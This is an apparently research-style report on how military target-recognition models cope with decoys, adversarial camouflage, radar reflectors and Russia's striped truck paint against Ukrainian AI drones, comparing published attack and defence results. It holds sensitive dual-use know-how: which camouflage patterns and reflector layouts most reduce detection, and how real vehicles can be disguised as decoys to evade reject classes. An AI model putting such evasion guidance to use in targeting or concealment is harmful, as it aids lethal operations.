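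*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports that the best threshold shifts considerably with the number and type of unknown objects, so a threshold tuned on one set of decoys may be wrong for a later set. For range profiles, *JointHRRP-Net* used OpenMax, which moves probability to an "unknown" answer when the network's description of an object is unusually far from what is typical of its class. JointHRRP-Net rejected unknown targets better than competing networks did.

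All these results may be too favourable. The held-out objects were ordinary vehicles, whereas decoy makers try to match the target's signature. The background shortcut in MSTAR may also help a network reject an unfamiliar vehicle because the grass around it is unfamiliar, in which case the network would also reject real tanks on new ground in the field. Swapping the backgrounds could test this, but none of these studies reports doing so.

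### Visible-light and infrared evidence, and the choice of examples

No published experiment seems to train a visible-light or infrared model on military decoys and test it on a type of decoy left out of training. The closest work uses other vehicles as the unknown objects. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022), from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, adds a module for detecting unknown classes to a recognition model. The combined model did better than many earlier methods on DSIAC, a US military collection of vehicle imagery. Safaei and colleagues believed theirs was the first work on the problem for ATR, but radar tests had begun at least 18 years earlier.

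Studies of everyday and medical images show which examples from outside the known classes are worth collecting. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) supports training on images close to the known classes. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found random photographs uninformative for spotting faults in manufactured goods, and reports that outlier exposure does not solve problems with very subtle differences. The difference between a well-made decoy and a tank might be about as subtle as that between a scratched part and a good one.

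The choice of outside images matters even more when an opponent also alters the image. *RODEO* (2025) compared a fixed set of ImageNet photographs with outside images made to suit each task. For brain scans, the fixed set gave a detection score of 69.3 without an attack and 0.0 under PGD, while the tailored images gave 76.3 and 68.4. For CIFAR-10 the two sets gave almost the same results, presumably because ImageNet photographs are already similar to CIFAR-10's. A military detector trained with holiday snapshots or ships as its outside images would probably fail under attack, as the brain-scan detector did with the fixed set. It needs images of real decoys or simulated ones, which fast radar simulators can now produce in minutes from a 3D model of the decoy.

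A large collection will still contain many easy examples. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, describes a remedy called outlier mining, which selects the outside images that are hardest for the current model and uses them in the next round of training. This concentrates training near the boundary, but it can select only from objects already in the collection.

### When no training can separate them

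Some decoys are beyond the reach of any training method. Let $A$ be the set of images that a model accepts as targets. Write $P_T(A)$ for the share of real targets it accepts and $P_D(A)$ for the share of decoys. For every possible model,

$$P_T(A) - P_D(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_T, P_D)$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 when decoys and targets produce the same distribution of images and 1 when no image could come from both. If it is 0, the two shares are equal, and a model that accepts 95% of tanks accepts 95% of decoys. A larger network or more training images would not change this, because the sensor has recorded nothing that distinguishes the two. If the distance is 0.3, a model that accepts 95% of tanks must accept at least 65% of decoys.

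The distribution covers every angle, distance and temperature at which the sensor sees the object, so a decoy that matches a tank from the front may still be distinguishable from the side. A decoy also doesn't have to imitate everything a tank does. Suppose a decoy looks exactly like a cold, parked tank. If only 10% of the real tanks in the imagery are cold and parked, a model can reject everything with that appearance and lose 10% of the tanks, but if 80% are, it loses 80%. The opponent partly controls this percentage by deciding how often to run the engines.

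The argument also applies only to the data the model receives. An inflatable tank that looks like a real one in visible light may have the wrong heat signature or radar echo, and a series of images may show that it never moves. Adding thermal, radar or repeated imagery can therefore let the model tell the two apart, though the opponent can respond by fitting decoys with heaters and reflectors.

When the distributions do differ, some model could separate them, but training may not find it. Suppose every known decoy lacks engine heat and also has badly shaped road wheels. The network can classify all its training examples correctly using heat alone, so training does little to make it use the wheels. A new decoy with a heater then passes as a real vehicle, even though its wheels are as bad as before. Training helps only to the extent that its examples cover the differences that remain in the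 next decoy.

This second kind of failure is at least repairable. The Duke thesis describes a system that updates the model with images collected during deployment, and reports that a small number of them quickly improved the detection of unknown objects. In a war, someone would first have to find out which of the collected objects were decoys. If an army bombs an inflatable tank and records a destroyed vehicle, it will label the decoy's image as a real target.

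### Fifty vehicles and 150 decoys

The number of decoys affects the result as much as the quality of the model does. Suppose an area contains 50 real vehicles and 150 decoys. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the vehicles and a share $b$ of the decoys, the share of accepted objects that are real is

$$\frac{50a}{50a + 150b}$$

The table shows this calculation for several cases. The counts are averages, so they include fractions. The two radar cases use the 2005 rates for confusers missing from the library.

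| Case | Vehicles accepted | Decoys accepted | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection at all | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| Known decoys: $a$ = 95%, $b$ = 5% | 47.5 | 7.5 | 86% |
| New decoy type: $a$ = 95%, $b$ = 60% | 47.5 | 90 | 35% |
| Half the decoys known, half new | 47.5 | 48.75 | 49% |
| Radar, 2005: $a$ = 90%, $b$ = 35% | 45 | 52.5 | 46% |
| Radar, 2005: $a$ = 65%, $b$ = 10% | 32.5 | 15 | 68% |
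| Matched signature: $a$ = 95%, $b$ = 95% | 47.5 | 142.5 | 25% |

An army that tested its model on known decoys would expect 86% of its reported targets to be real. Against a new type of decoy, 35% would be real, and the army would fire nearly three missiles for every real vehicle hit, assuming each missile hits what it is aimed at. The 60% in that row is hypothetical, but it is close to the 59% estimated for outlier exposure with 25 images per target.

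A stricter threshold raises the share of detections that are real targets, but the model misses more vehicles. In the radar cases, moving from the first setting to the second raises that share from 46% to 68% and the number of missed vehicles from 5 to 17.5. The better setting depends on whether the army is shorter of missiles or of time.

### Real vehicles made to look like decoys

A reject class also gives the opponent a new way to hide. Besides making a tank look like some other target or like empty ground, a crew can now make it look like a decoy, which may take only a cold engine, some loose fabric and parking among inflatable decoys.

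In the example with 50 vehicles, suppose the crews of 20 make them look like known decoys, so that the model accepts only 5% of these 20 vehicles. It still accepts 95% of the other 30, so it accepts 29.5 vehicles in total, along with 7.5 known decoys. The share of accepted objects that are real falls only from 86% to 80%. An army that tracked only this share would see little wrong, although the number of missed vehicles would have risen from 2.5 to 20.5.

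Real vehicles can be rejected without any such effort. Inkawhich trained the few-image classifier on MSTAR's standard 17° images, then tested it on known vehicles at 30°. Their confidence scores overlapped heavily with those of held-out vehicles at the usual angle, so a threshold strict enough to reject the held-out vehicles would also have rejected most of the known ones at 30°. Inkawhich concludes that this design can't both reject unknown vehicles and recognise known ones at a new angle. The earlier thesis reached a more optimistic conclusion, but its classifier had far more labelled images to learn from.

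Ordinary adversarial training keeps the label "tank" for altered images, which enlarges the set of images that count as a tank, and some decoys may fall inside it. Botschen and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Song and colleagues that making a network more robust to adversarial examples tends to weaken its detection of objects outside the known classes. When Botschen and colleagues altered the known images as well as the outside ones, results became much worse, so they altered only the outside ones, which leaves disguised tanks without protection.

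The full standard in *Out-of-Distribution Data* is that a system should accept known objects and reject all others, whether or not an attacker has altered them. These aims conflict near the boundary between the two groups, because an altered tank and an altered decoy can produce the same image.

The effect of a rejection depends heavily on whether an analyst reviews it. In the last example, an analyst would have 163 rejected objects to check, and about one in eight would be a real vehicle. When a missile selects its own target, no analyst reviews the objects it rejects, so a tank that it rejects survives.

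## Physical tests against camouflage covering a whole vehicle

Adversarial training on patches can make an image classifier far more resistant to stickers, including some that cover a fifth of the image. It is unclear whether this would help against a pattern wrapped around a whole vehicle, because none of the camouflage studies described below includes an adversarially trained detector in its main results. But their tests of ordinary detectors suggest that training on patches alone would not be enough.

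### Why a wrapped pattern is harder than a patch

Camouflage can cover nearly all of a vehicle except the windows, lights and tyres, while a patch leaves most of it unchanged. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed roof patches of about one square metre on full-size cars. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide shows about eight square metres to an overhead camera, so such a patch covers roughly an eighth of that area.

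A made-up detector shows why the area matters. Suppose it adds up evidence from the vehicle's surface. A completely unaltered vehicle scores 1, and a completely altered one scores $-m$. If the attacker alters a share $a$ of the surface, the score is

$$s = (1-a) - ma$$

and the detector reports a vehicle when $s$ is above 0.2.

| Training | $m$ | Patch, $a$ = 1/8 | Camouflage, $a$ = 9/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
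| Ordinary | 10 | −0.38 | −8.90 |
| On patches | 1 | 0.75 | −0.80 |
| Ignores altered surfaces | 0 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

Training on patches makes the detector give less weight to strange-looking surfaces, so it finds the patched vehicle. It still misses the camouflaged one, even if it ignores the altered surface completely, because the unaltered tenth of the vehicle's surface provides too little evidence. To find that vehicle, it would have to recognise something in the altered surface, such as its outline or shading. Real networks don't add up evidence this neatly, but they also have too little unaltered surface to work with.

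Curvature makes patches a poor substitute for camouflage in training. Wang and colleagues point out that patch designers normally paste a flat image onto a photograph, which is unrealistic when the surface is curved. A panel turned 60° away from the camera appears half as wide as it does straight on, and a camera behind a vehicle sees different panels from one in front. A ground-level camera can't see a patch on the roof, but a camera at any angle sees part of a full wrap.

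The attacker is also limited because one coat of paint has to fool the detector from every side. Patch training usually uses a new patch designed for each image, which is a stronger attack for the same area. A model trained that way might therefore cope better with camouflage than the difference in area suggests, but measuring how much better would require a test.

Camouflage covering a whole vehicle hides its normal colours and texture, which lowers detection accuracy even when the pattern isn't optimised against a detector. *ACTIVE* (2023), a camouflage study partly funded by South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, tested cars in a realistic simulator. The detector YOLOv3 had an average precision of 90.7% for cars in normal paint, 70.0% in random colours and 60.3% in a simple, unoptimised camouflage pattern. The study's own pattern lowered it to 19.5%.

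About 30 of the 71 points lost could come from unfamiliar paint alone. Engineers could train against that part with little extra computation by rendering vehicles in many random colours. But random patterns are a good substitute for designed ones only when they cause nearly as large a drop, as the thermal tests showed, and here the drop they cause is much smaller.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) compares patches with whole-vehicle changes on the same images. In aerial photographs from New Zealand, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 98.3% on unaltered cars. Two patch methods lowered it to 89.2% and 96.5%, while recolouring the whole car to resemble nearby grass, trees or buildings lowered it to 22.9%. Paint would probably produce a smaller gap, because it cannot give a car a new appearance for every image, as the software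 did. When the researchers projected such patterns onto small 3D-printed models, detection confidence still fell clearly.

### Training classifiers on patches

The best-known defence against stickers comes from Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They first found that training on PGD's faint changes was not enough. Against printed eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of a face image, the most robust PGD-trained network classified fewer than 40% of images correctly under a strong attack, and its clean accuracy was below 70%. Against stickers on stop signs, most PGD-trained networks did hardly better than an undefended one.

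Wu and colleagues then trained the network on images containing adversarial rectangles. For each image, the software found the position where a plain grey rectangle most increased the network's error, then used PGD to alter the pixels inside it. The rectangles covered about 10% of the face images and 5% of the traffic-sign images. The resulting network classified more than 90% of stop signs correctly under the sticker attack. Its accuracy on all clean traffic signs was about 95%, compared with 98.7% for the undefended network. On faces, the defence remained effective against patches covering 20% of the image, twice the area used in training.

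These results are strong, but the tests were small. The stop-sign test used 40 images, so each image accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and the face test covered ten people. All the attacks were digital. Wu and colleagues also assumed that an attacker would alter only a small part of an object to avoid suspicion. They gave a poster covering a whole stop sign as an example of what would look too suspicious. That assumption doesn't hold for tanks, because people expect them to be camouflaged.

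In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) let the attack search for a good position as well as a harmful pattern. Their patches covered 6.25% of each image. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. In the attacked columns, the patch could move, and an image counts as correct only if the network withstood all 33 attempts.

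| Patches in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 1.2 |
| Random colours, random place | 90.9 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 20.1 |
| Designed, fixed place | 89.9 | 14.9 | 97.9 | 6.1 |
| Designed, random place | 90.9 | 36.7 | 97.9 | 83.6 |
| Designed, searched place | 91.2 | 54.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 |

Training on designed patches did not reduce clean accuracy by more than half a point in any row. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so unlike clean ones that learning from them doesn't interfere with recognising clean images. The small losses in detectors trained on patches are consistent with this explanation.

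Training on a single camouflage layout may not protect a model against other layouts. The network trained with patches in one fixed corner classified 97.0% of traffic signs correctly when the patch was in that corner but only 14.4% when the patch could appear elsewhere, because it had learned only to ignore that corner.

Searching for the position needs up to five times as many forward passes. On CIFAR-10, keeping random positions and running 50 attack steps instead of 25 was a better use of computing. It raised robust accuracy to 64.3% with fewer than half the passes of the full search. On traffic signs, a search that used less computing by trying one direction at a time worked best.

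The network trained with searched patch positions also resisted universal patches, which use one pattern for every image. In a test with one such patch, its error rate was 9.1%, compared with 74.8% for the ordinary network. This is encouraging for defence against camouflage, which also has to use one pattern for every view. But camouflage would cover the centre of the vehicle, whereas Rao and colleagues kept all patches out of the central 10 by 10 pixels because covering that area significantly reduced accuracy simply by hiding the object.

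Patch attacks can also make it harder for a model to reject unknown objects. In *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022), an adversarially trained network was tested under rectangle attacks on CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 87.5% of images from known classes, and its AUROC for telling known classes from unknown ones was 76.4%.

### What simulated and toy cars show

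Camouflage studies have mainly tried to make patterns that still work outside the software that produced them. *ACTIVE* shows that early patterns did this badly. Dual Attention Suppression (DAS), from 2021, covered only part of the car. *FCA* (2021) covered the whole car and did better than DAS in its own digital tests. YOLOv3's average precision on the painted car was 52.1% in the FCA software, but *ACTIVE* reports 92.3% for the same pattern in a game engine with realistic lighting, where reflections from the metal hid much of the pattern. In the wider test in *ACTIVE*, both DAS and FCA harmed detection less than random colours did.

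The 2022 Differentiable Transformation Attack (DTA) lost less of its effect when moved to the game engine, going from 16.9% to 42.0%. *ACTIVE*'s own pattern went from 1.3% to 7.3%. A defence tested only in the software that produced the pattern could therefore face an attack that hardly works elsewhere, or one that works nearly as well on a realistic car.

Results on simulated cars do not reliably predict results on physical ones either. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own pattern with others on simulated cars and on a 1:24 toy car. The others included GRAC (2025), GCAC from *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), and RAUCA-E2E from *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024). The table gives YOLOv3's average precision in per cent, and the last two columns show how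 much of the precision for normal paint remained.

| Paint | Simulated | Toy car | Share left, simulated | Share left, toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 52.5 | 91.3 | 100 | 100 |
| DTA | 19.3 | 83.3 | 37 | 91 |
| ACTIVE | 34.6 | 32.8 | 66 | 36 |
| GCAC | 15.2 | 56.2 | 29 | 62 |
| GRAC | 11.2 | 62.7 | 21 | 69 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 12.1 | 34.5 | 23 | 38 |
| R-PGA | 2.3 | 28.4 | 4 | 31 |

The six patterns ranked differently in simulation than on the toy car. ACTIVE went from weakest to second strongest, and GRAC went from second strongest to second weakest. An engineer who chose a pattern for adversarial training by its simulated score could easily pick one that has little effect in practice.

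Even toy-car results vary between laboratories. On a 1:10 model of a different car, *ACTIVE* reported that its pattern lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 90.8% to 8.8%, compared with 32.8% in the test by Lou and colleagues. YOLOv7, a newer detector, had an average precision of 48.8% on the same 1:10 car.

Lou and colleagues tested only detectors with ordinary training, but their results suggest that some of these resist camouflage better than others. They designed their pattern against YOLOv3 and tried it on other detectors. It reduced the average precision of five conventional detectors to between 2% and 25%. Two large general-purpose models fell less, DINO from 89.9% to 74.2% and GLIP from 93.9% to 67.5%. A large ordinary image classifier had likewise done better against unfamiliar attacks than smaller, adversarially trained ones. For DINO and GLIP, though, this was only a transfer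 attack, and a pattern designed against either of them might do far more damage.

All of these vehicles were civilian cars. A tank has more surface to paint, but its turret breaks up the pattern when it turns, and its tracks stay largely unpainted. A defended model might be able to rely on those features to recognize the tank. They might also make the pattern less effective, in which case an undefended model would do better too.

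### Rendering camouflage during training

*RAUCA* (2024), the predecessor of RAUCA-E2E, recommends adversarial training with its own camouflage as a remedy. The recommendation is reasonable, but the paper does not measure how such training affects robustness or clean accuracy, or explain how to fit the rendering into training.

The literal min-max method would design a new pattern against the current detector at every update. Lou and colleagues used 20,000 steps with eight views each, or 160,000 views, to design one pattern. *CNCA* (2024) used 40,960 images five times each, or about 205,000 views, plus nearly 130,000 images to train and test its renderer. At 160,000 views per pattern, 10,000 training updates would need 1.6 billion views, which is far too many for most laboratories.

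A more practical method would train in rounds, as Bayer and colleagues did with patches. Engineers would design a pattern, train the detector on it from many angles, and then design another against the improved detector. Five rounds for ten vehicle types would take 50 patterns and about 8 million views. That is as many images as 68 passes through COCO, which is large but manageable. The total could be smaller, because *ACTIVE*'s pattern also worked on car models not used to design it, and on trucks and buses. Five rounds might still be too few, as they were with patches.

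Researchers have already reduced the rendering work for attackers. RAUCA-E2E stores images of the vehicle in advance to avoid repeating calculations, and defenders could do the same. Lou and colleagues' method can build its three-dimensional scene from photographs instead of a designer's model. That would work well for an army's own vehicles, but it would work for an opponent's new vehicle only if someone had photographed it from all sides.

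The effect on everyday accuracy is harder to estimate. Patch training reduces it only slightly, but that result may not hold for full camouflage, because a patched car keeps most of its normal appearance. A detector trained on fully camouflaged vehicles would have to rely more on shape, and might misclassify more sheds and boulders as vehicles. It might also classify more decoys as real vehicles, since an inflatable tank has roughly the right outline and the detector would have been trained to ignore unusual surfaces. Engineers would need to include decoys in the same training and measure both kinds of error.

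### Radar reflectors that work from any direction

Radar has no direct equivalent of a painted pattern, but an opponent could place metal reflectors on and around a vehicle. Earlier simulations, including the one by Peng and colleagues, assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. Lemeire and colleagues instead searched for reflector arrangements that would mislead a classifier from any direction covered by MSTAR.

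Three reflectors fooled A-ConvNet on 40.7% of the images it had classified correctly, four on 69.1%, and eight on 82.2%. When the attacker knew the radar's exact direction, a single reflector succeeded 99.2% of the time. Tests that assume this knowledge may therefore overstate the danger from an opponent who doesn't know the radar's flight path.

Random arrangements of four reflectors succeeded only 7.4% of the time, even though they also faced all sides. Training a classifier on randomly placed reflectors would therefore give it mostly easy examples, so engineers would have to run the search during training. Lemeire and colleagues did not test any defence, but they found that arrangements designed against A-ConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, so keeping the classifier secret would not be enough protection.

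The 2022 experiment by Peng and colleagues is still the closest thing to a defence test. Training on computed reflectors gave a network partial protection against them. The experiment ran a physical simulation inside the training loop, and limited the computation by having the attack try only one starting arrangement for 20 steps. The standard test attack tried 100 arrangements for up to 90 steps each, which is up to 450 times as much searching. Some of the remaining errors may come from this difference, and a longer search in training might reduce them.

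The two studies differ, so it is hard to predict how well that defence would work against reflectors meant for all directions. The attacker in the 2022 test could fit the reflectors to each image, which is harder to defend against than one arrangement for every view. But Lemeire and colleagues point out that the earlier method could put reflectors in the vehicle's radar shadow, where a real one would return no signal. Some of its attacks were therefore impossible to carry out.

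The newer simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, as well as cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. It also assumes that the reflectors are placed precisely, and some of the computed positions might obstruct a hatch or a sight. The arrangement is no longer optimal if the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings. These omissions probably make the attack look stronger than it would be, though including the missing echoes could either weaken or strengthen it.

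Several looks from different directions might also help the defender. If each look independently had a 69% chance of failing, all three looks would fail 33% of the time. But the same reflectors would be present each time, so the failures would probably be correlated and the real figure higher.

### What each kind of test can show

Tests on full-size vehicles are the best guide to whether a defence will hold in the field, followed by tests on scale models, simulated vehicles and digitally altered photographs. Each step down this list is cheaper and easier to control.

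| Setting | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Whether a new attack defeats the defended model, over thousands of images | Whether the pattern survives paint, light and curved surfaces |
| Simulated vehicle | The separate effects of angle, distance and weather | Real reflections, dirt and camera faults |
| Scale model | The effects of printing, real light and a real camera | Long distances, haze, motion and full-size materials |
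| Full-size vehicle | Performance of the whole system under the conditions of the test | Other places, seasons and vehicles, unless someone repeats it |

Wu and colleagues argue that digital tests give a lower bound on robustness, because a printed attack faces difficulties that a digital one does not. A defence that withstands the strongest digital version of an attack should therefore also withstand the printed version, which is a good reason to begin with digital tests. But the argument applies only to the kind of attack tested, so results against a digital rectangle are little evidence of how a model would handle a painted hull.

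Tests with scale models add real light but shorten the viewing distance. Lou and colleagues photographed their 1:24 car from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to 4.8 to 12 metres for a full-size car. These distances suit their study of self-driving cars, but a surveillance drone may be hundreds of metres away or more, where the vehicle occupies far fewer pixels and haze reduces the contrast.

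Full-size tests are rare. In 2021, Du and colleagues noted that earlier attempts to cover entire cars had used simulators and, at most, toy cars. Lou and colleagues still used a toy in 2026. The exceptions, such as the printed roof patches and the thermal stickers on real cars, covered smaller areas or targeted other sensors. Only the roof patches have been tested against a detector trained to resist patches.

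Any physical test of a defence also needs an undefended detector tested on the same vehicle. In the toy-car comparison, undefended YOLOv3 kept an average precision of 83.3% against DTA. GCAC lowered it to 23.5% in normal light but only to 81.5% in low light. A defended detector that scored 82% against DTA, or against GCAC in low light, would look robust even though it had done only about as well as the undefended one.

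## What is known from the battlefield and from field trials

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how an adversarially trained target-recognition model performed in combat or in a military field trial. The closest case from the war in Ukraine is a group of Russian trucks painted in black-and-white stripes, and nobody has published figures on whether the paint worked. DARPA, the American defence research agency, has started a programme to attack military AI systems under field conditions, but the programme does not develop defences and seems to have released no results yet.

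### Trucks in zebra stripes

In spring 2026, Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front. One of its drones is the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene aircraft that costs $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, wrote in June that the operator reportedly selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it without further steering.

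Photographs of a striped KAMAZ truck appeared at the end of May. In *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, Khomenko traces one of them to a 30 May report. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) reported that by 1 June there were pictures of KAMAZ and Ural trucks in two patterns, one with fairly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. The paint covered even the wheels and tyres. It resembles the "dazzle" camouflage that the British navy gave its ships in 1917 to make their course and speed hard to judge through a periscope.

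Different units were probably trying different designs. RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might show the patterns already evolving, but both patterns were in circulation within about two days of that first report, too soon for Russia to have been responding to a Ukrainian software update. The photographs show that the paint exists, but not how many trucks carry it or whether anyone ordered it.

### What the experts think

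Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks look different from the images the model learned from. He said Ukraine would need thousands of images of painted trucks to retrain its model, and Russia could then change the paint. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, agreed that the patterns would affect a detector if its training images didn't include them.

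De Cubber also said that a military model might be unusually easy to fool because engineers train it to recognise a narrow range of targets. They don't want a model trained on military buses to report school buses, for example. Ukraine's drones look for targets on roads that civilians also use. Training a model to recognise trucks in any paint would make it harder to fool with stripes, but could also make it report more civilian trucks.

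Others doubt that the paint does much. A Russian military blogger thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms (*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana). Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not stop his unit from burning the trucks (UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026)). The blogger's doubts carry a little more weight because they go against his own side's interest, while Kolesnyk would have good reason to say the same thing even if the paint were working. None of these people cited a test.

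The laboratory results suggest that the paint has a moderate effect on a daylight camera. In the *ACTIVE* tests, a simple pattern reduced detection less than half as much as one designed to fool a detector, and the Russian stripes look like a simple pattern. Designing a more effective pattern would require a copy of the drone's model or a good substitute, and there is no public sign that Russia used either.

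Paint should have less effect on a thermal camera. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that the stripes would offer very little protection if the drones detect targets mainly with the thermal camera. The stripes may still offer some protection in sunshine, because black paint gets hotter than white and the pattern could show up faintly in a thermal image, though it would probably disappear at night.

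### Why nobody can tell whether it worked

Video of a burning striped truck would prove only that the paint sometimes fails. To measure the paint's effect, someone would have to compare how many painted and unpainted trucks the drones flew past without noticing on the same roads in the same weeks.

The comparison wouldn't need much data if the effect were large. About 30 trucks of each kind would usually be enough to reveal a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 60%, while a fall to 80% would take about 200 of each. Ukraine may well have this footage, but a spokesman for Brave1, the government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL only that both sides keep adapting, and declined to give specifics.

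Public strike counts can't show whether paint protects trucks from drones. ACLED (2026), an organisation that records armed conflict, lists 362 Ukrainian strikes on Russian logistics in Crimea and three other occupied regions, and nine in ten of the strikes it recorded in the campaign were by drone. A fall in strikes after May could be due to paint, jamming, nets over the roads or fewer trucks, while a rise might only mean that Ukraine launched more drones.

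### The operator's part

The paint also has to fool a person. Brave1's spokesman said that a human always authorises a strike. Humphreys's UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory wrote in July that remote operators still fly the drones (*Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, 2026). In September, however, a defence source told Janes (2026), a defence publisher, that most Hornet strikes use AI guidance and targeting. These accounts are compatible if the operator chooses the truck and software steers the final dive.

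A person can see a zebra-striped truck more easily than a dark green one. Newdick therefore argues that the paint is useful mainly when software is searching on its own, in places where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching the video.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If an operator notices a share $h$ of trucks and the model independently flags a share $m$, then together they find

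$$1 - (1-h)(1-m)$$

Suppose paint cuts $m$ from 90% to 60%. An operator who watches one drone's video closely and notices 80% of trucks would find 92% with the model's help, down from 98%. An operator who supervises several drones and notices only 20% would find 68%, down from 92%. The same weakness in the model causes about four times as many additional missed trucks in the second case. Robustness therefore becomes more important as armies give each operator more drones.

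### Tyres on bombers, and decoys

The trucks had a precedent in the old tyres that Russia began laying on the wings of parked bombers in about August 2023, apparently to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored ones. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

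Newdick treats Moore's remark as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. The remark is also the closest thing to an official statement that an improvised countermeasure works on such models. But Moore gave it as an example in a wider discussion of AI and data, without naming a model or giving an error rate, and it doesn't show that any missile missed a bomber because of tyres.

There is better evidence that decoys waste ammunition. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026), who fought at Pokrovsk, describes the unarmed drones that Russia mixes into its attacks on Ukraine. They carry a lens that makes their radar echo resemble an armed drone's. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. But this evidence is about air defence as a whole, in which many decisions depend on people and conventional radar processing.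 Although he now runs a company that makes decoys, Maurin states that the effect of deception on automated classifiers has been proposed but not observed.

### Learning from the enemy's paint

When engineers retrain a model in wartime on photographs of striped trucks, they are responding to a harmful change that the enemy found, and they learn of it after the model has missed some trucks. Adversarial training uses the engineers' own software to search for such changes before the model goes into use.

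Retraining uses real examples, with the mud, faded paint and camera blur that simulated attacks often get wrong. However, it covers only patterns somebody has already used, and someone must first find the trucks the model missed. That is fairly easy with zebra stripes, which stand out to a person reviewing the video, but it would be much harder with a subtle pattern.

Ukraine needs images from many different encounters, with different trucks, angles and light. Humphreys's "thousands of images" may be easy to reach in number, since a camera that records 25 frames a second collects 3,000 in two minutes, but those frames would be nearly identical. Engineers could fill some of the gaps by painting stripes on simulated trucks. If they also varied the width and direction of the stripes and added swirls and blotches, to prepare for patterns that Russia has not tried yet, retraining would start to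 turn into adversarial training.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* noted in June 2025 that people still had to modify and train drones' AI models for new or complex conditions.

Marijan warned that retraining a model too heavily on one pattern might make it flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. A model retrained only on the newest pattern can also lose accuracy on older ones, as happened when Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues added attacks one after another. Engineers therefore have to include plain trucks, earlier patterns and civilian vehicles in each update, and test the model on all of them.

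If the retraining goes well, the painted stripes would make trucks easier to recognize. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck, so a drone could be trained to look for the stripes. Russia could respond by painting stripes on wrecks or cheap decoys, and the model would then need training examples of those too.

### Time and money per cycle

Marijan called the paint quick and cheap, which is surely right for one truck. There seem to be no published figures for what a full cycle costs either side, so comparing their costs requires assumptions.

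Time probably matters most. If updated software reaches the drones $R$ days after a pattern is first sighted, and a new pattern appears every $T$ days, the model would be out of date for a share $R/T$ of the time, as long as $R$ is shorter than $T$. This assumes that every truck is repainted overnight. With $R$ at 14 days, the share is 23% if Russia changes the pattern every 60 days and 70% if it does so every 20.

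Russia can't repaint a whole fleet at once. If the work takes 30 days at a steady pace, fewer than half of the trucks will have the new pattern when Ukraine's updated model arrives on day 14, and the average over those two weeks will be only about 23%. Slow painting lets Ukraine photograph the new pattern and retrain its model before most of the fleet has benefited.

Retraining may also cost Ukraine less than new patterns cost Russia, because Russia has to pay for every truck, whereas Ukraine trains a model once and copies it. If a new pattern cost $100 a truck, an invented figure, covering 2,000 trucks would cost $200,000. Labelling 5,000 images at a dollar each would cost $5,000, and further training of an existing detector usually takes hours or days of computing. Testing the update and installing it on drones already at the front could cost more than the labelling or the training.

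The delay could be the larger problem for Ukraine. Janes's source said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day. At that rate, Ukraine would launch about 1,500 drones, worth roughly $9 million, with an outdated model during a two-week delay. Most would not be wasted, since operators can still pick targets themselves and many targets aren't trucks. Newdick reports that Moore worried programmers could spend a great deal of time on one disguise and gain very little once the next one arrived.

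Adversarial training would be most useful in the days before an update is ready. In the break-even calculation, only vehicles in disguises the model hasn't yet learned would count as attacked inputs. An army that can retrain in three days therefore has less reason to accept a permanent loss of clean accuracy than one that needs three months. The reason to accept that loss is strongest for missiles that sit in storage for years without software updates.

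It is not publicly known whether the Hornet's model had any adversarial training, so even a reliable report that stripes had fooled it would not show that such training had failed.

### DARPA's view of the evidence

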